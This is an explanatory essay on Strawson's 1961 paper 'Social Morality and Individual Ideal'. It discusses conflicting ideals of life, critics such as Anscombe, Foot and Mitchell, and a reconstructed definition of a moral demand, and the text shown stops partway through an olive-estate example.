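# Strawson's distinction between social morality and individual ideals of life

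## What question was Strawson answering in 1961?

P. F. Strawson (1919–2006) was an English philosopher who worked mostly at Oxford. He is known for his work on language, knowledge and metaphysics, and wrote little about ethics. In *Social Morality and Individual Ideal*, published in the journal *Philosophy* in 1961, he separated two things that the word "morality" can cover. One is the rules and mutual claims that people need in order to live together. The other is the various pictures people form of a life worth living, many of which contradict each other.

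Suppose two people are neighbours. One has given away most possessions and arranges each day around prayer and silence. The other is building up a chain of shops, works until midnight and thinks a quiet life is a wasted one. Neither wants the other's life, and each may think the other is badly mistaken about what life is for. Yet each expects the other to tell the truth about the crack in their shared wall and to do something about a gas leak, and each would have a grievance if the other failed. They don't have to agree on how to live before either can complain about the gas. Strawson places the two ways of life in the "region of the ethical" and the expectations of honesty and safety in the sphere of morality.

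Strawson's main question in the paper was how social morality and individual ideals of life bear on each other. He began with an answer that he called crude. An ideal life usually needs an organised society around it. A shopkeeper needs suppliers who deliver what they promised, and even a contemplative needs neighbours who keep the peace. No society can exist unless its members regularly observe some rules, so anyone with an ideal has a reason to want such rules. On this account morality is "a kind of public convenience", which does not matter in itself, although everything that matters depends on it. Strawson called this the minimal conception of morality. He thought it useful for analysis but inadequate as it stood, and he spent much of the paper repairing it.

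The crude answer needs revising because it does not fully answer an older question: what interest does the individual have in morality? It works for people who already have a developed picture of the good life, and Strawson observed that such pictures tend to come from refined minds in fairly comfortable circumstances. But societies make demands on everybody. A slave can agree that some system of rules is better than none and still have no stake in the rules that keep him a slave.

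### Narrow and broad senses of "morality"

In its narrow sense, "morality" means the rules about how people should treat one another, such as not lying, not injuring others, keeping promises and helping someone in danger. In its broad sense, it covers everything that bears on how to live, including what to admire and how to spend one's own time. Suppose a gifted pianist with no dependants and no concerts booked gives up music to watch television all day. The pianist has wronged nobody, and so has done nothing immoral in the narrow sense, but someone using the broad sense can still ask whether the choice is a moral failing.

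Ordinary usage will not settle which sense is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* says that no single definition is likely to suit every discussion. Its main distinction is between a descriptive sense (the code that a society or group in fact puts forward) and a normative one (roughly, the code that people have good reason to accept). This is easy to confuse with the distinction between narrow and broad senses. Strawson's account of morality is narrow, and it starts out descriptive, from the demands that actual societies make. Part of his problem is then to say which of those demands count as moral.

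Strawson's use of "ethical" for ideals and "moral" for rules is his own, and readers who treat the words as synonyms, as many people do, will misread him. He did not follow this usage strictly himself. He listed medical ethics among the codes that his account of morality could easily accommodate, though in his scheme it is the morality of a profession. He also left open whether morality is simply a part of the ethical or whether no such simple relation holds. The two overlap, since duty itself can be somebody's ideal.

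### The views Strawson opposed

Strawson's footnotes cite only two philosophers as opponents, G. E. M. Anscombe and Philippa Foot. He identifies his other targets only by their doctrines. He usually objects that a philosopher notices something true about moral life and exaggerates it into a complete account.

One example of this is the claim that moral rules must be universal, meaning that a rule counts as moral only if people regard it as binding on all human beings. Strawson pointed out that very different sets of rules hold different societies together, and that one society may require quite different things of its different classes. A defender can rescue universality by a formal trick, saying that a rule for Samoan witch-doctors applies to everyone in the world, on condition that they are witch-doctors in a society like Samoa's. Strawson found this futile, understandably, since any rule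 could pass the test that way. A defender can also say that the one universal rule is to perform the duties of one's station in one's society. Strawson thought this more tempting but still not quite satisfactory.

Strawson's own answer keeps a smaller universal element. Every moral community requires something like justice of its members, in that they may not make claims on others while rejecting every claim others make on them, and a few very general obligations are found almost everywhere. These requirements don't determine the detailed rules, and a moral demand may be, as he put it, one made "of Spartans by other Spartans, or of a king by his subjects".

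He also opposed the idea that each person makes their own moral principles. It derives from Immanuel Kant's idea of legislating for oneself, and a version was current in Oxford when Strawson wrote. Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, attributed one to her contemporary R. M. Hare. She took Hare to teach that if a man makes it his supreme principle never to kill the innocent, nobody can convict him of error, because that simply is his principle. Anscombe thought self-legislation absurd, and wrote that one might as well call every private decision a vote carried by a majority of one to nil. Foot also disliked the idea and spoke of a "private enterprise theory of moral criteria", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018). She argued that nobody can turn hand-clasping three times an hour into a moral duty just by taking the right attitude to it, because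 a moral duty needs some background connection with human good or harm.

Critics had already criticized this picture by 1961, and Strawson added an explanation of where it comes from. He held that a system of moral demands cannot exist unless most of the people under it acknowledge some of those demands as obligations. Philosophers, he thought, exaggerate this truth into a deliberate choice of principles, so that everyone appears "grandly but implausibly" as a lawgiver. In reply, he pointed out that other people train us into our morality and that we have only a limited choice of the communities we belong to.

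Anscombe's own thesis was more radical, and it threatened the notions on which Strawson meant to build. She held that philosophers should give up the concepts of moral obligation and moral duty, along with the special moral "ought", if they psychologically can. She argued, largely on historical grounds, that these concepts grew out of a view of ethics as law, which needs a lawgiver. Jews, Stoics and Christians believed in a divine lawgiver, so they could speak intelligibly of what God's law required. Later philosophers kept the vocabulary without the lawgiver. She compared this to people still using the word "criminal" after they had abolished and forgotten their criminal courts. The word would keep its solemn effect but lose its meaning. She thought philosophers should ask whether an act is unjust or untruthful instead of whether it is "morally wrong".

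Strawson replied that duties and obligations, as people ordinarily speak of them, involve nothing mysterious. They come with offices, jobs and relationships, often in an explicit list. He quoted an unnamed professor for whom being moral meant behaving like a professor. When we call a soldier or teacher conscientious, we mean we can rely on them for sustained effort in that role, and we are not reporting a belief in supernatural commands.

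This answers at most part of the charge. Anscombe accepted that if I order potatoes and the grocer delivers them, then in normal circumstances I owe the grocer money. She rejected the emphatic "ought" that sounds like an absolute verdict on what someone has done, with no judge left to deliver it. She had also considered a society's "norms" as a substitute for divine law, but was unimpressed, given how bad such norms can be. Pointing to offices with duties attached does not answer that objection, because Strawson still needs a way to tell a demand that morally binds from one that a powerful group merely enforces. His conditions for a moral demand are the nearest thing in the paper to a full reply. The system must also protect those subject to it, and people must generally acknowledge some obligations under it.

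Foot, Anscombe's colleague at Somerville College, had tried to justify morality in another way. In "Moral Beliefs" (1959) she argued that everyone has reason to cultivate the virtues, including justice, because the virtues benefit the person who has them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the argument through her comparison with bodily injury. Whatever else people want, they have reason to want working limbs, since they will need them for almost any purpose. Foot thought people need the virtues in the same way, because they pursue their purposes among others who can help or hinder them. The obvious objection is that honesty can sometimes do a person serious harm, or even get them killed. Foot replied that one should judge the settled disposition to be just, not the single act that harms the person who does it.

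Strawson agreed that everyone under a moral demand must have some interest in the system it belongs to, but he called it an exaggeration to represent all morality as prudence. A system of moral demands also needs people who are generally ready to recognise the claims of others when they cannot plausibly expect to gain by doing so. That readiness may need a psychological explanation, but its existence needs no more argument than the existence of morality.

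How much this damages Foot is hard to say, because Strawson's only reference to her is a one-line footnote. Her argument concerned the disposition as a whole, so individual acts that go against a person's interests do not refute it. The more serious difficulty is that people acknowledge claims without first working out that the habit benefits them, so Foot's argument supplies a reason for being just that most just people never consider. In 1972, for reasons of her own, she abandoned the claim that morality coincides with self-interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Philippa Foot* record her saying that the early view had faltered over justice, since a just person must be ready to go against their own interests. Strawson had urged something close to this in 1961.

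### Reception

In 1974 Strawson reprinted the paper in a collection of his essays. Routledge reissued the volume as *Freedom and Resentment and Other Essays* (2008), with the paper as its second chapter, directly after the title essay. "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) argues that we hold one another responsible through attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and that no discovery about determinism could require us to give them up. Strawson later remarked that the two papers "effectively embody all I have thought or have to say" in moral philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson* quotes the rest of the sentence, in which he admits that moral philosophy never interested him as much as the other fields he worked in. Anil Gomes recalls in The Philosophers' Magazine's *P.F. Strawson at 100* that Strawson used to joke he would turn to moral philosophy only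 when his powers were waning.

"Freedom and Resentment" now dominates the philosophy of moral responsibility, though its fame came late. In *On Contemporary Moral Philosophy, Wittgenstein, and P. F. Strawson* (2025), an interview with Mindaugas Gilaitis, the Leuven philosopher Benjamin De Mesel dated its great influence to the last twenty or thirty years. The 1961 paper has drawn far less attention. By about 2016, Crossref, a registry that tracks citations between scholarly publications, had recorded only sixteen works citing it, a tiny number for a philosopher of Strawson's standing. Five of them appeared in journals of education or moral education and one in a journal of family therapy. The count is certainly too low, since it omits Basil Mitchell, who made the paper the centrepiece of *Liberal Humanism*, a chapter of the Gifford Lectures, and said he could not do better than discuss Strawson's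 formulation of that position.

Interest in the paper has since grown, partly in political philosophy, where Gerald Gaus and others cited it in the 2010s while debating which rules a society can justify to all its members. More of the interest comes from readers of "Freedom and Resentment" who want to know what Strawson meant there by "moral". De Mesel and Cuypers (2024), in *Strawson’s Account of Morality and Its Implications for Central Themes*, call the 1961 paper's influence "very limited" and consider this a loss both for debates about the nature of morality and for understanding the more famous essay. They argue that Strawson's separation of ideals from social demands underlies his later contrast between resentment and indignation, and that it answers critics who thought he overlooked power.

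Hieronymi (2024), in *Strawson's Ethical Naturalism*, finds in the same pages an early form of the naturalism that Strawson set out at length only in the 1980s. On this view, a working human society must have some system of rules that people mostly follow, and no sceptical argument can dislodge that system. She also observes that much of Strawson's picture of the rules that regulate a society is close to that of the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whom Strawson does not cite in his footnotes. Hart published *The Concept of Law* in the same year, 1961, and thanked Strawson in the preface for reading the manuscript.

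## What are individual ideals, and can conflicting ones all be true?

Strawson opened the 1961 paper with eight examples of individual ideals:

- devotion to duty or to the service of others, to the point of forgetting oneself
- personal honour and magnanimity
- asceticism, contemplation and retreat
- action, dominance and power
- the cultivation of luxury
- simple human solidarity and shared work
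- a refined and complicated social life
- a constantly renewed closeness to nature

Strawson added that a great many other ideas could also serve. An idea belongs on the list if people do in fact build a view of how to live around it. He did not rank the eight or derive them from an account of human nature or any other theory, and he included dominance and power, which few moralists would recommend.

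The same ideal may seem merely attractive to a person at one time and the only sane or decent response to being alive at another. Strawson gave the stronger form a motto from Shakespeare's *Antony and Cleopatra*, "The nobleness of life is to do thus". Antony says this while embracing Cleopatra and refusing to hear the messengers from Rome, but in the second act he is back in Rome and agrees to marry Caesar's sister.

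Most people change course less dramatically than Antony, but Strawson thought that many do something similar in imagination. Their idea of the best life shifts with age and experience, and also from day to day or even hour to hour, depending on what they are reading or how well they feel. Disagreement about the good life can therefore occur within one person, as well as between people with settled views, which is how philosophers often picture it. Someone might finish a biography of Napoleon wanting to command something, then visit a monastery the next day and no longer see the appeal.

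### One ideal, several or a blend?

Someone might reply that these pictures only seem to conflict. Perhaps they are parts of one composite ideal, which we see properly when we are calmer and which has a place for ambition, friendship and solitude. Strawson allowed that a few exceptional people may have such an ideal, but he thought it "rarer than we sometimes pretend". He also pointed out that their situation differs from the one he had in mind. That seems right. If my neighbour has fitted every attraction into one harmonious plan, it doesn't follow that I have such a plan and have failed to notice it. Strawson's claim about rarity, however, is empirical, and he offered no evidence for it.

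The American philosopher Charles Morris had already published some evidence in *Varieties of Human Value* (1956), a study of what students in different countries wanted from life. Morris wrote descriptions of thirteen "Ways to Live" and asked students to rate each from 1 (dislike it very much) to 7 (like it very much), with 4 for indifference. The students came from the United States, Canada, England, Norway, Italy, Pakistan, India, China and Japan, according to Rivkin's *Man's Aspiration Similar Everywhere Soc. Rel. Lecturer Finds in Survey*, an early report in Harvard's student newspaper.

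Several of the Ways resemble items on Strawson's list. Way 3 is sympathetic concern for others, Way 11 is meditation on the inner life and Way 12 is adventurous deeds. Way 7 is a deliberate blend of action, enjoyment and contemplation, so it comes closest in the study to a composite ideal. *A Comparative Research on the "Ways-To-Live" by Morris' Value Scale* (Tanaka and Kosukegawa, 1968) reprints Morris's rankings for three countries, along with a later Japanese survey by other researchers. The table gives the rank of five of the thirteen Ways by average rating.

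| Way to live | US, 1951 | China, 1948 | Japan, 1949 | Japan, 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve the best that man has attained | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 3. Show sympathetic concern for others | 7 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 6. Constantly master changing conditions | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 7. Integrate action, enjoyment and contemplation | 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 13. Obey the cosmic purposes | 13 | 1 | 13 | 7 |

The 2,015 American students ranked the blend first and obedience to cosmic purposes last, while the 523 Chinese students ranked obedience to cosmic purposes first and the blend sixth. Rivkin reports that each of the thirteen Ways was the first choice of some students in every culture, and that the blend was among the top choices everywhere. The blend could be a top choice among the Chinese students and still rank sixth, because a Way can be many students' first choice but have a middling average if enough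 others dislike it.

Students who favoured one Way generally did not reject the rest. In 1967 Tanaka and Kosukegawa gave the questionnaire to 90 male students at a Japanese university, whose average rating was above the indifference point for seven of the thirteen Ways. The top seven averages were within 0.6 of a point of each other. The same researchers also tested 47 students at Christian seminaries, whom one would expect to be more single-minded. The seminarians rated obedience to cosmic purposes well above the next Way, at 5.78 against 5.19, but their average was also above the indifference point for seven Ways. These averages don't prove that any individual student liked seven ways of life, but they fit Strawson's description better than the view that each person has a single ideal and no feeling for the others.

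The popularity of the blend is more awkward for Strawson, since it suggests that many people at least want a composite ideal. But a student can give Way 7 the top mark without having such an ideal, which would have to settle questions like whether action or contemplation should give way when they clash. All the subjects were students, a group likely to have the education and comfort that Strawson associated with developed ideals. Tanaka and Kosukegawa also admit that the students found it hard to take in everything a description implied. Kilby's later study, *Values of Indian, American, and Japanese university students*, used 32 value statements instead.

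Strawson gave more weight to a second objection to his picture, that people mostly live in one way, whatever they imagine. A tax lawyer who dreams of the desert goes on practising tax law, so an observer has grounds for saying which of the lawyer's ideals is dominant in practice. Strawson granted this but thought we exaggerate it, because we know most people in only one or two settings and tend to dismiss whatever doesn't fit our idea of them as a phase or a mood. In any case, his subject was the imagination, where people can identify with ways of life that they'll never act on and that would upend their lives if they did.

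### Wishing for lives one cannot lead

Strawson thought this readiness explains much of the pleasure of reading novels, biographies and histories. It also explains why someone who gives striking expression to an ideal can win lively sympathy from people who live very differently, as when a reader with a family is deeply moved by the life of a hermit.

Nobody can live out every ideal that attracts them. But Strawson observed that a person can, without inconsistency, follow one ideal as steadily as anybody and still strongly want other people to follow incompatible ones. Someone who feels this way will find the doctrine that the ideal life is the same for everyone "intolerable", as Strawson said he did.

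Strawson then admitted that he had made this sound too easy. Ideals still conflict when different people live by them, because people's lives affect one another and one of those lives is one's own. Someone who is glad that the world contains both developers and lovers of wild places may live beside a wood that a developer wants to clear. Strawson answered that this person can fight the developer and still be glad, in a general way, that such people exist.

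The difficulty is greater with some ideals than with others. A person can retreat into contemplation without much help from others, but a life of dominance requires people to dominate, and they may not want that. Strawson did not discuss this when he introduced the wish. The rest of the paper partly answers it, since social morality limits what anyone may do to others in pursuit of an ideal. Someone who wants every ideal on the list to flourish therefore has to want a fairly mild version of some of them.

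### "Truths but no truth"

Strawson thought that general statements about human beings can grip the imagination in the same way as ideals of life. They may belong to a metaphysical system or a religious myth, or stand alone as maxims. He named writers of such statements, including Pascal, Goethe, Nietzsche and Tolstoy, but gave no examples. Pascal wrote that all human unhappiness comes from not being able to stay quietly in a room. Goethe's Faust, translating the opening of St John's Gospel, rejects "the Word" and settles on "In the beginning was the Deed". Pascal's remark suits an ideal of contemplation and Faust's an ideal of action, and a reader may find each profoundly true at different times.

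Strawson held that nobody could combine such statements into one coherent body of truth without destroying their character. He concluded that the region of the ethical is one "where there are truths but no truth". He made the same point about Matthew Arnold's famous phrase about seeing life steadily and seeing it whole, which he thought absurd advice because "one cannot do both".

The one case Strawson discussed was the quarrel between Bertrand Russell, the philosopher and mathematician, and the novelist D. H. Lawrence. The two became friends in 1915 and soon fell out. According to a passage Strawson quotes, Russell had thought there might be something in what Lawrence said but finally saw that there was nothing. Lawrence told Russell to go back to mathematics and "leave talk about human beings alone". A spectator who knows both outlooks may say both that Russell is right and speaks for civilization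 and that Lawrence is right and speaks for life. Strawson thought it absurd to hope that anyone could reconcile the two attitudes, but not absurd to want both to exist, in conflict.

The claim that conflicting ideals can all be true can't be literally correct, because if two statements contradict each other, at least one of them is false. If withdrawal from the world is the only sane way to live, then a life of action isn't sane, and sympathy for both views can't make both true. So either the views don't really contradict each other or "true" has an unusual meaning here.

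The suggestion that each view captures part of the truth is sensible for Russell and Lawrence, but it is hard to find in Strawson. On this suggestion, Russell saw the importance of reason, Lawrence saw the importance of instinct, and both went wrong only in claiming too much. But parts of the truth ought to fit together, at least in principle, and Strawson called the attempt to fit these views together "wholly futile". *Morality and personal ideals* (2026), a handout for a university ethics course, stays closer to his words when it describes many local truths and no single global one, although "local" could mean true of one part of life or true for one kind of observer.

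Another reading brings Strawson close to Isaiah Berlin (1909–1997), the Oxford historian of ideas who made value pluralism famous. Berlin held that there are many basic human values, that they often conflict, and that sometimes there is no common measure for weighing one against another. He also held that they are objective, so choosing between them is not just a matter of taste, like choosing between tea and coffee. Spontaneity and the capacity for careful planning, to take one of his examples, are both fine qualities, but nobody can have both in full. On this view, conflicting ideals don't contradict each other, because two things can both be good even though no single life has room for both. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* remarks that his account of pluralism contains many ambiguities and even obscurities.

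Berlin's pluralism would make good sense of Strawson's wish to see many ideals realised, and of his feeling that something is lost when one disappears, but it fits the rest of the text less well. Strawson described the pictures as "certainly incompatible and possibly practically conflicting". "Practically conflicting" covers Berlin's kind of conflict, in which a person or a society can't have everything. "Incompatible" is a stronger claim, and Strawson asserted it with more confidence. He also never called ideals objective, and it would be odd for him to stress that they vary with a person's physical state if he thought of them as discoveries.

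Another possibility, suggested by Strawson's later philosophy, is that Lawrence's view is true from one standpoint and Russell's from another. In the interview by Gilaitis and De Mesel, De Mesel explains an argument from Strawson's book *Scepticism and Naturalism*. A table is not really solid from the standpoint of physics, but it is from the ordinary standpoint, and there is no "super-standpoint" from which one could show that physics alone is right. If the same holds for views of life, nobody can see life whole, because that would take a super-standpoint. But the later argument is about science and everyday experience, and it reconciles them. The two descriptions of the table stop competing once we say which standpoint each belongs to, whereas Strawson thought that Russell's and Lawrence's views still competed.

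Strawson's own words best support the reading on which calling a picture of life "true" expresses the hold it has on us. We want to call these pictures truths, he wrote, "while they hold us captive". He thought that anyone who mocks the whole idea of a profound truth is guilty of mild bad faith, because most of the mockers succumb to such truths too. Of Russell and Lawrence, he wrote that the spectator may *say* that each is right, not that each is right. Near the end of the paper, he remarked that a person who sympathises with many ideals "will not consistently believe" in such a thing as the truth about life, which leaves room for moments when the person does believe in it. The passage as Mitchell quotes it in the Gifford Lectures lacks this clause, although it is the best evidence for Mitchell's own interpretation.

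This reading also makes sense of the remark about Arnold, because seeing life steadily means staying inside one picture, and seeing it whole would require stepping outside it. Conflicting ideals, then, can't all be true in the ordinary sense, but Strawson needed only the claim that one person can honestly feel the force of each. The weakness of this reading is that it describes how ideals seem to a spectator better than what a believer means by them. Pascal meant that people are unhappy because they cannot sit still, not that a certain thought about rooms had a hold on him.

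### Describing diversity and praising it

So far Strawson has mostly been describing people. He then said that his account could also be taken as "a positive evaluation of evaluative diversity", and that any loss of variety "would impoverish the human scene". A reader can accept the description without the praise. A strict Platonist could agree that most people move between pictures of the good life, but think this shows they are confused. Even a reader who feels the attraction of different ideals may not want the diversity. For example, someone who is thrilled by stories of conquest may sincerely hope that there are no more conquerors.

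Strawson gave no argument for his praise of diversity. He presented it as an expression of one more ideal, saying that the multiplicity of conflicting pictures is itself the essential element in one of our pictures of man. Mitchell objected in the Gifford Lectures that Strawson has an ideal of his own, imaginative sympathy with the ideals of others, and that by Strawson's own theory we are free to take it or leave it. The objection is fair, but Strawson had already said most of it himself. It follows that nobody can use the praise of diversity as a neutral starting point for defending a kind of society.

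Mitchell also attributed to Strawson a background belief that human beings create themselves, and expressed it with the existentialist slogan that their existence precedes their essence. This belief is harder to find in the paper. Strawson did say that people make their pictures of life for themselves, but he also said that these pictures capture their imagination, and he didn't say anywhere in it that people are free to become whatever they choose.

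### Mitchell's objections

Mitchell also complained, in his Gifford Lectures, that Strawson put quite different things on one list. Some ideals are vocations. They are answers to the question "how shall I live?", and a person can adopt one without thinking that anybody else should. Someone drawn to a life close to nature need not disapprove of city people. Other ideals are answers to the question of how a human being should live. Mitchell put the service of others in this group, along with the command to love one another, which Strawson mentions later in the paper. He thought a person could scarcely adopt these as a mere personal preference, still less as a passing one.

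Strawson can reply that he had noticed the difference. His third sentence says it may seem to someone that he should live in a certain way, "even that a man should live" in that way. Strawson treated this as a difference in how people hold an ideal, which seems better than Mitchell's division of the list. Mitchell counted asceticism as a vocation, for instance, but many ascetics have thought that everyone else was wasting their lives, and some people devote themselves to nursing without believing that everyone should.

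The reply does not fully answer the objection, though. Someone who holds that all human beings ought to love one another can't also want some people to remain committed to dominance and power without making exceptions to that "all". Strawson's attractive combination of following one ideal and wanting its rivals to flourish is open only to people who hold their ideals as vocations. Mitchell ends the lecture with the philosopher J. L. Mackie's remark that nobody can genuinely adhere to an ideal while subordinating it completely to some resultant of all ideals. Strawson did not ask for complete subordination, and he allowed people to take sides, but a convinced Christian would still find that he had described Christianity from the outside.

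Mitchell next objected to Strawson's treatment of the profound truths. An ideal tells people how to live, he argued, but a general view of human nature describes what they are like, and descriptions can be false. His examples were Christianity and Marxism. Their adherents present them as candidates for truth, and would consider it a fatal flaw if either could not do justice to the observed facts or to accepted science. Mitchell also asked why anyone should take a profound truth seriously if the question of its truth never arises.

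The best reply is that Mitchell changed the examples. Strawson had writers and maxims chiefly in mind, and a maxim works by drawing attention to something. Pascal's remark about the quiet room is false as a statistical claim, since toothache also makes people unhappy, but that doesn't weaken it as a maxim. Christianity and Marxism include definite claims about what happened in Judaea or what will happen to capitalism, and facts can count against those. Strawson cannot rely entirely on this reply, because he said that metaphysical systems and religious myths may also contain profound truths. Even his chosen case, Lawrence, includes factual claims. Lawrence believed in a "blood-consciousness" that exists independently of the brain, and he was wrong about that. A reader can reject the physiology and keep Lawrence's sense that educated people live too much in their heads, but not every ideal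 would survive the loss of its factual claims. A monk who stopped believing in God might still value silence, but would probably stop getting up at three in the morning to pray.

Mitchell's last objection was that people can test ideals. If a picture of life presents itself as the only satisfactory one, we can ask whether it does satisfy, or would if someone persevered with it. A picture that took no account of hunger, sexual desire, the need for company or the certainty of death would not be a serious picture of human life. In daydreams we can ignore such things, but not when we are deciding how to live. (Mitchell had a related argument about marriage and property, where he thought that a society has to adopt definite rules and cannot do so without favouring some ideal.)

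Strawson could accept nearly all of this. He called it absurd to hope for a reconciliation between Russell and Lawrence, but he did not say that ideals are beyond criticism, and Mitchell overstated the case in describing Strawson's ideals as closed to rational argument. The test also removes less than Mitchell suggested, since all eight ideals on Strawson's list would pass it in some form. Ascetics, for example, know about hunger and use it as a discipline. The question "does it satisfy?" has no neutral answer either, because people who have lived by an ideal for years tend to judge satisfaction by its standards. A retired general and an old nun might both report a satisfying life, but a twenty-year-old could not use those reports to decide which of them to follow.

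People do still persuade one another about ideals. In *The Concept of Morality*, a 1970 doctoral thesis, McCarney considered how to win over somebody who sees no point in a whole way of acting. Reasons that make sense to people who act that way may not look like reasons to an outsider, so McCarney suggested describing in concrete detail the life of someone who does see the point or, better still, letting the outsider watch such a person. Novels and biographies do much the same, though a vivid example can mislead as easily as it can teach. So Mitchell was right that more can be said for and against an ideal than Strawson's paper allows, but Strawson had good reason to doubt that such persuasion would ever bring people to agree on one.

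## What turns a social rule into a moral demand?

People with incompatible ideals still need much the same things from their neighbours, and Strawson based his account of morality on that shared need. Some ideals logically require an organised society. Nobody could lead a life of refined social complexity on an uninhabited island, and a man of honour needs other people who understand honour and could insult his. Other ideals depend on society in practice. A hermit might in principle survive alone, but many hermits have relied on other people to bring them bread.

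On the minimal conception, morality consists of the rules that hold such a society together. Every society needs some rules of this kind, but that doesn't mean any one rule is necessary in every society. The minimal conception therefore doesn't limit what the rules can require. A rule that everyone must stand when the chief enters would count as moral if it helped hold the society together, and so would a rule that the lowest caste must carry the water.

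One objection to stopping there is that being moral matters in itself. Someone who returns a lost wallet isn't usually thinking about the upkeep of society. Strawson saw "a lot in this objection", but he still wanted the minimal conception as a tool for analysis. Our ordinary notion of morality is vague, and he suggested that it might have grown out of the interaction of the rules societies need and the ideals people admire. If so, it helps to look at the rules on their own first. De Mesel and Cuypers describe the minimal conception as a model, an idealised object that we compare with the real one to see where the two differ, much as physics students learn how a frictionless pulley works before considering what friction adds.

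### Groups and their demands

Strawson's basic unit is the "socially sanctioned demand", which a group makes on a person with its approval and power behind it. It makes the demand because the person belongs to the group, holds a position in it or stands in some relation to another member. Rules state such demands in general form, as "Nurses must record every dose" does for what a hospital demands of each nurse.

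Strawson deliberately kept the notions of a society and of sanctioning vague, because people belong to many groups at once and some of those groups lie inside others. Family members demand that parents feed their children, but so do neighbours, schools and courts. Outsiders often support a profession's demands too. Patients as well as fellow doctors, for example, expect a doctor to keep secrets. The demands of a military caste may get much less outside support. An officer who refuses a duel might be disgraced among his fellow officers, while civilians think he was sensible. Strawson also allowed that an intimate relationship can have an internal morality as private as the relationship itself. Two friends may have agreed never to lend each other money, with no penalty for asking except some coolness between them.

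Because of this flexibility, the minimal conception covers too many demands. A gang that controls a district can demand a weekly payment from every shopkeeper there, with its full approval and power behind the demand. Nobody thinks the shopkeepers are morally obliged to pay, but the minimal conception cannot explain why not, since the gang may even be what keeps order in the district.

### Having a stake in the rules

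Strawson traced the trouble to the word "sanction", which is connected with permission and approval but also with power and penalty. The people who approve and enforce a society's rules may be only "the dominant sub-group", with everyone else belonging to the society in the sense that they have to obey. But when we say that society sanctions a demand, we tend to imagine that the same people approve the rules, enforce them and live under them.

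Everyone needs some rules, but a person may have no stake in the particular rules of their society. Similarly, everyone in a crowded lifeboat benefits if somebody takes command, but a passenger whom the captain plans to throw overboard doesn't benefit from having that captain. If I have no place among those who sanction the demands on me, and the system protects no interest of mine, then a demand may bind me in some sense, but meeting it is, in Strawson's words, "scarcely what I am morally obliged to do".

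That sentence mentions two things a person might lack: a place among those who sanction, and a protected interest. Strawson first said that a moral obligation requires at least one of these and perhaps both. He then made the second a firm requirement, holding that a demand on someone is a moral demand only if it belongs to a system that also makes demands on other people in that person's interest. He called this a tautology, "though not an easy one", so he took it to follow from the meaning of "moral demand", though seeing this takes some thought.

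A person must have an interest in the system of demands, though that interest need not extend to each demand. Keeping an inconvenient promise may not benefit me at all, but it is enough that others have to keep their promises to me.

### One hypocrite and a village of them

Having a stake in a system is different from accepting its claims. Strawson admitted he would have liked to derive acceptance from interest, so that anyone who knowingly belonged to a moral community would acknowledge some obligations to its other members. But he saw that the argument would depend on using "membership" in two senses. A person can be a member in the sense of living under a community's rules and benefiting from them without being a member in the sense of accepting their claims.

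A villager might borrow his neighbours' ladders and accept their help at harvest, but give something back only when he expects to benefit. This policy is consistent, and if he is clever he may get away with it for life. But he has to be a hypocrite. He must complain about unfairness like everyone else and look sorry when he returns a ladder late, because people would stop lending to him if he admitted that their claims meant nothing to him. His pretence works because most of the others are sincere.

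If the whole village adopted his policy, each person would return a ladder only when keeping it would be worse for them, and nobody would regard another's claim as a reason to act. Strawson held that the village would then have no system of moral demands, so nobody in it would be subject to a moral demand. The villagers might still bargain with and threaten one another. Strawson therefore thought that people under a system of moral demands must generally acknowledge some of those demands as real obligations, although any one person may not.

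Strawson makes two separate claims here, and neither implies that such a village could never exist. The first is conceptual, that without general acknowledgement, whatever the villagers have is not a morality. The second is about human nature, that egotism as thorough as this is rare. One can imagine villagers who all pretend while each believes the others are sincere. For a while their village would look like any other, but on Strawson's view they would be wrong to think they had a morality. Hieronymi considers a similar case, a society that secures obedience entirely through surveillance and penalties, or entirely through fear of punishment in the afterlife. She believes Strawson would refuse to call it recognisably human.

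The requirement of acknowledgement is fairly weak. It is met if most people accept some obligations, even if not everyone accepts every demand. The lone hypocrite is therefore still morally obliged to return the ladder. This is surely right, since otherwise anyone could cancel a debt by ceasing to care about it.

### A definition

Strawson never put these pieces together in one sentence. A reconstruction might go like this:

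A demand on a person is a moral demand if (1) a group makes it because of the person's membership, position or relationships, and backs it with the group's approval and power; (2) it belongs to a system that also makes demands on others in that person's interest; and (3) people under that system generally acknowledge some of its demands as obligations.

When both interest and acknowledgement are present, people have claims on others and accept others' claims on themselves. Strawson thought everybody would recognise this reciprocity as characteristic of morality.

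The reconstruction goes further than Strawson did by implying that social rules need only interest and acknowledgement to count as a morality. Strawson presented both as necessary, but said only that adding them gives a conception that begins to match our ordinary one. The definition may be too broad, because it covers a golf club that requires members to repair the holes they make in the turf. Each member benefits when the others do it, and most of them think they really ought to. Strawson might have accepted the club's rules as a very small morality, since he was happy to talk about the morality of a profession or a social class.

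Most legal systems would also meet Strawson's conditions. He thought that law and morality largely overlap, and that the way law holds a political society together is "a coarse model" of how moral demands hold groups together. He did not say how to tell a legal demand from a moral one when both meet his conditions. This may not matter much for his purposes, since he mainly wanted to separate moral demands from mere impositions, and many laws are also moral demands. But it means that his conditions are not a complete theory of what makes morality special.

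### Three versions of an olive estate

On an estate owned by a few families and worked by field hands, the main rule might be that the hands must bring in the harvest and may not leave.

In the first version, the hands have no claims on the owners. The owners usually feed them, because hungry people pick slowly, but everyone regards an owner who lets a hand starve as merely careless with his property. The demand that the hands stay is socially sanctioned, since the owners approve of it and have the men and dogs to enforce it. The condition of interest fails, because nobody has to do anything for the hands' sake. The hands may also work purely out of fear, without acknowledging any obligation.

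But suppose that priests have taught the hands for generations that serving the owners is their duty, and that most of them sincerely believe it. They now acknowledge the demand, but it still doesn't serve their interests, so on Strawson's account they are mistaken and have no moral obligation to stay. The owners may have a good morality among themselves. They return each other's strayed mules, pay their gambling debts and despise anyone who doesn't. But most of the people on the estate are not part of that morality.

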